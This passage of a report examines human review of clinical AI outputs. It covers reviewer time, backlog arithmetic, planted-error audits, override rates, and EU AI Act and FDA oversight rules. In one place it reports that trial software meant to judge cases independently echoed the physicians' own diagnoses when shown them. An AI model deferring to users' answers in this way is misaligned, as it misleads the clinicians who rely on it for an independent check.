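| Condition | What it requires | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protected time | Hours set aside for review and a limit on cases | Observation |
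| Competence | Clinical skill, and knowledge of where the tool fails | Observation |
| Full record | Access to the patient's history as well as the output | Expert opinion |
| Authority | Power to reject an output without someone else's consent | Observation |
| Independence | A view formed apart from the output, and no stake in the answer | Trial, with mixed results |
| Feedback | Regular news of which decisions were right | Observation |
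| Named owner | A person or team who must answer for the queue | Trial, in part |

The most consistent evidence is that reviewers need enough time. VHA staff named lack of time as a barrier almost everywhere, and Cigna's case is an extreme example. AHRQ adds that hospitals often bring in AI to lighten clinicians' work, but clinicians may get that benefit only by checking its output less carefully. A hospital therefore can't count on the tool to free up the time needed to review its output, and has to set aside those hours separately.

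Competence helps but is not enough. In the mammogram experiment, experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. Knowing the particular tool probably matters too. In its *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), the American Medical Association tells physicians to be wary if a developer gives no information about when its tool is more likely to fail. A cardiologist who knows that pacemakers cause errors in the ECG tool can check whether the patient has one, which a general course on AI would not teach her to do.

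The support for giving reviewers the full record comes from expert opinion and a few persuasive examples, such as the old ultrasound that settled Mr Osei's case. No study described here gave some reviewers the record and withheld it from others. More information may also mislead reviewers, as earlier mammograms may have done when the London panels turned down women with cancer.

Authority looks important if you compare Duke's nurses, who had to persuade a doctor, with UCHealth's, who could send a team themselves. But formal authority is less useful if using it brings extra paperwork and legal risk, as in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example. A hospital can't remove the legal risk, but it can require a one-line reason for every decision, so that agreeing is no longer the quicker option.

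A randomised trial has tested one form of independence, forming a view before seeing the AI's output. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. Some saw the diagnosis from a customised GPT-4 before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards. The software then compared the two sets of diagnoses and produced a critique of each. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first.

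The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the AI first scored about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, and that difference was statistically significant. The AI scored 87% by itself, so following it early usually helped. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the tool is wrong. It therefore seems to be only limited evidence against the German screening study's rule that the radiologist reads first. Even a good tool's advice sometimes did harm. Among physicians who answered first, the score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's advice and fell in 12.

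Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians' answers influenced the software, although it was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the software was given them first, and 3% when it was not. A hospital that wants an AI tool as a second opinion should therefore hide the clinician's answer from it. The software should also enforce the order in which the clinician and the tool answer, because six of the 43 physicians who were meant to answer first did not fully follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers.

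A reviewer also needs to have no stake in the answer, though the evidence for this kind of independence is weaker. Doctronic's doctors and Cigna's medical directors each worked for or with a company that gained from one answer, but nobody has compared them with outsiders judging the same cases.

Feedback was associated with better results at Penda and at the VHA, where Rogal and colleagues found higher completion at centres that monitored their reviews and adjusted the process. Neither study isolated the effect of feedback. The form of the feedback probably matters, because the physicians in the invented-drug experiment learned every patient's outcome immediately and kept trusting meaningless labels. Totals are easier to learn from than single cases. For example, a reviewer who hears that 30 of the last 100 outputs she rejected were right learns how often her rejections are wrong, which a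 single case can't show her.

The VHA's trial partly supports making a named person responsible for review. Ordering each centre's team to review more patients led to many more completed reviews. However, the trial did not test naming one person, and warning centres of consequences did not help. The AMA gives more specific advice, based on expert opinion. It suggests establishing who must review a tool's outputs and act on them, and whether the seller or the buyer is accountable for monitoring the tool's performance.

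### Nine hours of review a day

Protected time is the easiest condition to put a number on. Suppose a tool produces 200 outputs a day and the software holds 28% of them, about the same share as in the orthopaedic test. If each review takes ten minutes, the hospital needs

200 × 0.28 × 10 = 560 minutes,

or about 9.3 reviewer hours a day for 56 cases. Ten minutes is a reasonable guess. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took 10.5 to 11.5 minutes per case on average, and they had short written cases instead of years of hospital records.

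If the hospital supplies fewer hours and reviewers keep taking ten minutes, the unreviewed cases pile up.

| Reviewer hours a day | Cases reviewed a day | Backlog after 20 working days | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3 | 56 | 0 | None |
| 8 | 48 | 160 | 3.3 working days |
| 7 | 42 | 280 | 6.7 working days |
| 5 | 30 | 520 | 17.3 working days |

One full-time reviewer working eight hours a day can review almost all the cases that arrive, but the backlog still grows by eight cases a day unless the caseload or reviewing time changes. After a month, each new case waits more than three working days.

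Even 9.3 hours a day is too few in practice. There are 70 held cases on some days and 40 on others, and reviewers can't save spare time from a quiet afternoon for a busy one. Reviewers also take holidays. If the tool runs seven days a week and the reviewers work five, they need about 13 hours in total each working day.

A hospital without enough hours for review has two easy ways to eliminate the backlog. It can shorten the reviews. With five hours for 56 cases, each would get just over five minutes, and the hospital could still record that a clinician reviewed every one. Or it can lower the confidence threshold so that the software holds only 30 cases a day and releases the other 26 without review. In the orthopaedic test, 62% of the held outputs were wrong. At that rate, about 16 of the 26 would be wrong, though probably fewer because the software would release the least doubtful cases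 first.

The VHA lengthened its list, and many centres streamlined their reviews to cope. Duke considered its nurses' workload when choosing the cut-off for alerts. Duke's approach is better because a manager who sets a threshold can estimate the errors it will let through and decide whether to accept them. When reviews get shorter, nobody has to make that decision, and the completion figures may even improve.

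### Telling a real review from a nominal one

Time per case is the easiest check, since software can record when a reviewer opened the case, which documents she looked at and when she decided. A reviewer who never opened the patient's record has not done a case review. If complicated cases take no longer than simple ones, or times halve whenever the backlog grows, the reviews have probably become superficial. Long times are much less informative, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is away.

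An override rate is hard to interpret unless the hospital also knows how many of the outputs were wrong. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 held outputs and override 20. The first reviewer's queue contains 20 errors, and the reviewer corrects 18 of them and wrongly changes two right answers. The second reviewer's queue contains 200 errors, and the reviewer corrects 15 and wrongly changes five right answers. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the first catches 90% of the errors and the second catches 7.5%. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean good review either, since a reviewer who distrusts the tool may reject good outputs.

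Comparing reviewers' override rates is more informative if the software assigns cases at random. If four reviewers each override about 24 of 200 cases and a fifth reviewer overrides two, chance can't explain the gap. The hospital still has to find out who is right, because the fifth reviewer may be careless or the other four too suspicious.

A hospital can directly measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting test errors. It takes past cases with known outcomes, attaches outputs it knows to be wrong, and mixes these cases into the queue. Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, but not which cases they are, and the software must remove each test before it can affect anyone's care. One test a day adds less than 2% to a queue of 56 cases. If reviewers reject 14 of the first 20 tests, the best estimate is that they catch 70% of errors, but the 95% confidence interval runs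 from 46% to 88%. After 100 tests with the same success rate, the interval narrows to between 60% and 79%.

The tests must also include correct outputs, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A hospital can then estimate how many wrong outputs its reviewers correct and how many correct ones they make wrong. The orthopaedic and acute-care studies of held outputs lacked both figures. The best test errors are the tool's own past mistakes, because invented errors may be much easier or harder to spot.

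In a blind second review, another clinician judges a random sample of cases without seeing the AI output or the first reviewer's decision. Unlike Utah's second review, this can find errors that the first reviewer accepted, which are the errors a nominal review misses.

Doctors often disagree, as the physicians who rated Penda's visits did, so disagreement alone does not show that the first reviewer was wrong. Having two blind reviewers judge each sampled case can show how much disagreement to expect. If they disagree with each other in 15% of cases and with the first reviewer in 16%, nothing looks wrong. If they instead disagree with the first reviewer in 30%, and she nearly always sided with the tool, automation bias is a likely explanation. Sampling 5% of the 56 daily cases would take the two reviewers about an hour a day in total.

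### What the EU and US rules ask for

The European Union and FDA texts on AI focus on making review possible, and neither generally requires a hospital to hold a doubtful medical output until somebody has examined the case. They are less demanding than Toro-Tobon suggests in saying that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

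Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must build them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

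The requirement on automation bias is weak because it covers only awareness. Even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan did worse when the advice was wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think normal use of the system endangers people's health or rights, it must suspend that use and inform the developer and the authorities. "Support" could include time, but the article sets no minimum and leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. The logs may not help much with nominal review either, unless they also record what the reviewer did.

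Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Their developers and users originally had until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates:

| Systems | Date from which Articles 14 and 26 apply |
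|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private clinic could therefore buy a scan-reading tool in 2027 and, if the design never changed significantly, use it for years without either article applying. The same regulation softened the Act's training rule. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

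The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through device law, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from testing, but the concern is reasonable if device law ends up with weaker oversight rules. Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

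The American document has a narrower purpose. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for clinicians escapes regulation as a medical device. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January. It is guidance, so it does not bind anyone by itself, although the law it interprets does. The full text is available in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by a consultancy. To escape regulation, software must meet four criteria:

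1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Mr Osei's ECG tool fails the first criterion, as would any tool that reads mammograms. The FDA recommends meeting the fourth criterion with a plain-language account of how developers built and tested the software, including which patients were in the data and where its performance is uncertain. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, so in practice it still counts as a device, although the National Law Review points out that the revised guidance dropped most of the wording under which such software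 automatically failed the third.

The FDA's test is whether a clinician could check the recommendation, not whether anyone does. Software could meet all four criteria even if its recommendations go to a doctor who has half an hour to review 90 cases. Developers can supply explanations and an override button, but only the hospital or insurer can give the reviewer enough time, and neither text specifies how much.

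### When the reviewer is weaker than the tool

All of these conditions assume that a good review improves decisions. The main objection is that review no longer does so once the tool is more accurate than the reviewer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 75% without the AI and at most 85% with it, while the AI alone scored 87%. The two-point difference was not significant, but the physicians added nothing measurable to the AI's score. They also took more than ten minutes a case. The trial used GPT-4, which dates from 2023 and has since been replaced by much stronger models, so physicians would probably compare less well with the AI if the trial were repeated today.

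A hospital could answer that reviewers see only the held cases, where the tool does much worse than usual. This is a good answer if the flags work well, but not if the held cases are hard for everybody or if most of the held outputs are correct too.

A better answer is that written cases leave out the reviewer's main advantage, which is access to information the tool doesn't have. In these experiments the physician and the AI had the same written information, and the AI reasoned about it better. Mr Osei's cardiologist found an ultrasound result that the tool had never received, so she didn't need to be better than the tool at reading ECGs. This answer is weaker if the hospital gives the tool the whole record. The reviewer's advantage then shrinks to things that nobody wrote down, and a reviewer who works only from the record doesn't know those either. She would have to phone the ward or speak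 to the patient to find out.

The hospital can also limit what a weaker reviewer may do alone. Suppose ten of the 100 outputs in a queue are wrong. A reviewer corrects seven of them but spoils nine of the 90 right ones, so the queue ends up with 12 errors instead of ten. Now suppose a second clinician must confirm each of her 16 overrides, and approves 90% of the good ones and a third of the bad ones. About seven errors remain. The extra check takes 16 short reviews, and the process now removes errors overall instead of adding them, provided that the second clinician is that good at telling good overrides from bad ones. The breast screening panels work similarly, since no single reader's suspicion is enough for a recall.

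Making somebody accountable for each decision, which some people give as a reason for review, may justify naming a responsible doctor. But it doesn't make the decision more accurate, and Toro-Tobon argues that it moves responsibility from developers to clinicians who are already short of time. An audit sample can detect many of the failures that follow an update to the tool, without delaying anyone's treatment. The risk of such failures, which others give as a reason for review, is therefore a reason to audit, but only sometimes a reason to hold outputs until someone has checked them.

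The objection is therefore right about some queues, and a hospital can find out which by testing its reviewers on a mix of planted errors and correct outputs. Where reviewers spoil more correct outputs than they fix wrong ones, even with a second clinician confirming overrides, the hospital should stop holding those cases for review and audit them instead. It should also repeat the test from time to time, even if the tool stays the same, because AHRQ warns that clinicians who rely on AI may gradually lose the ability to do the task themselves. A reviewer who was better than the tool at the start may no longer be three years later, unless she regularly reads some cases without it.
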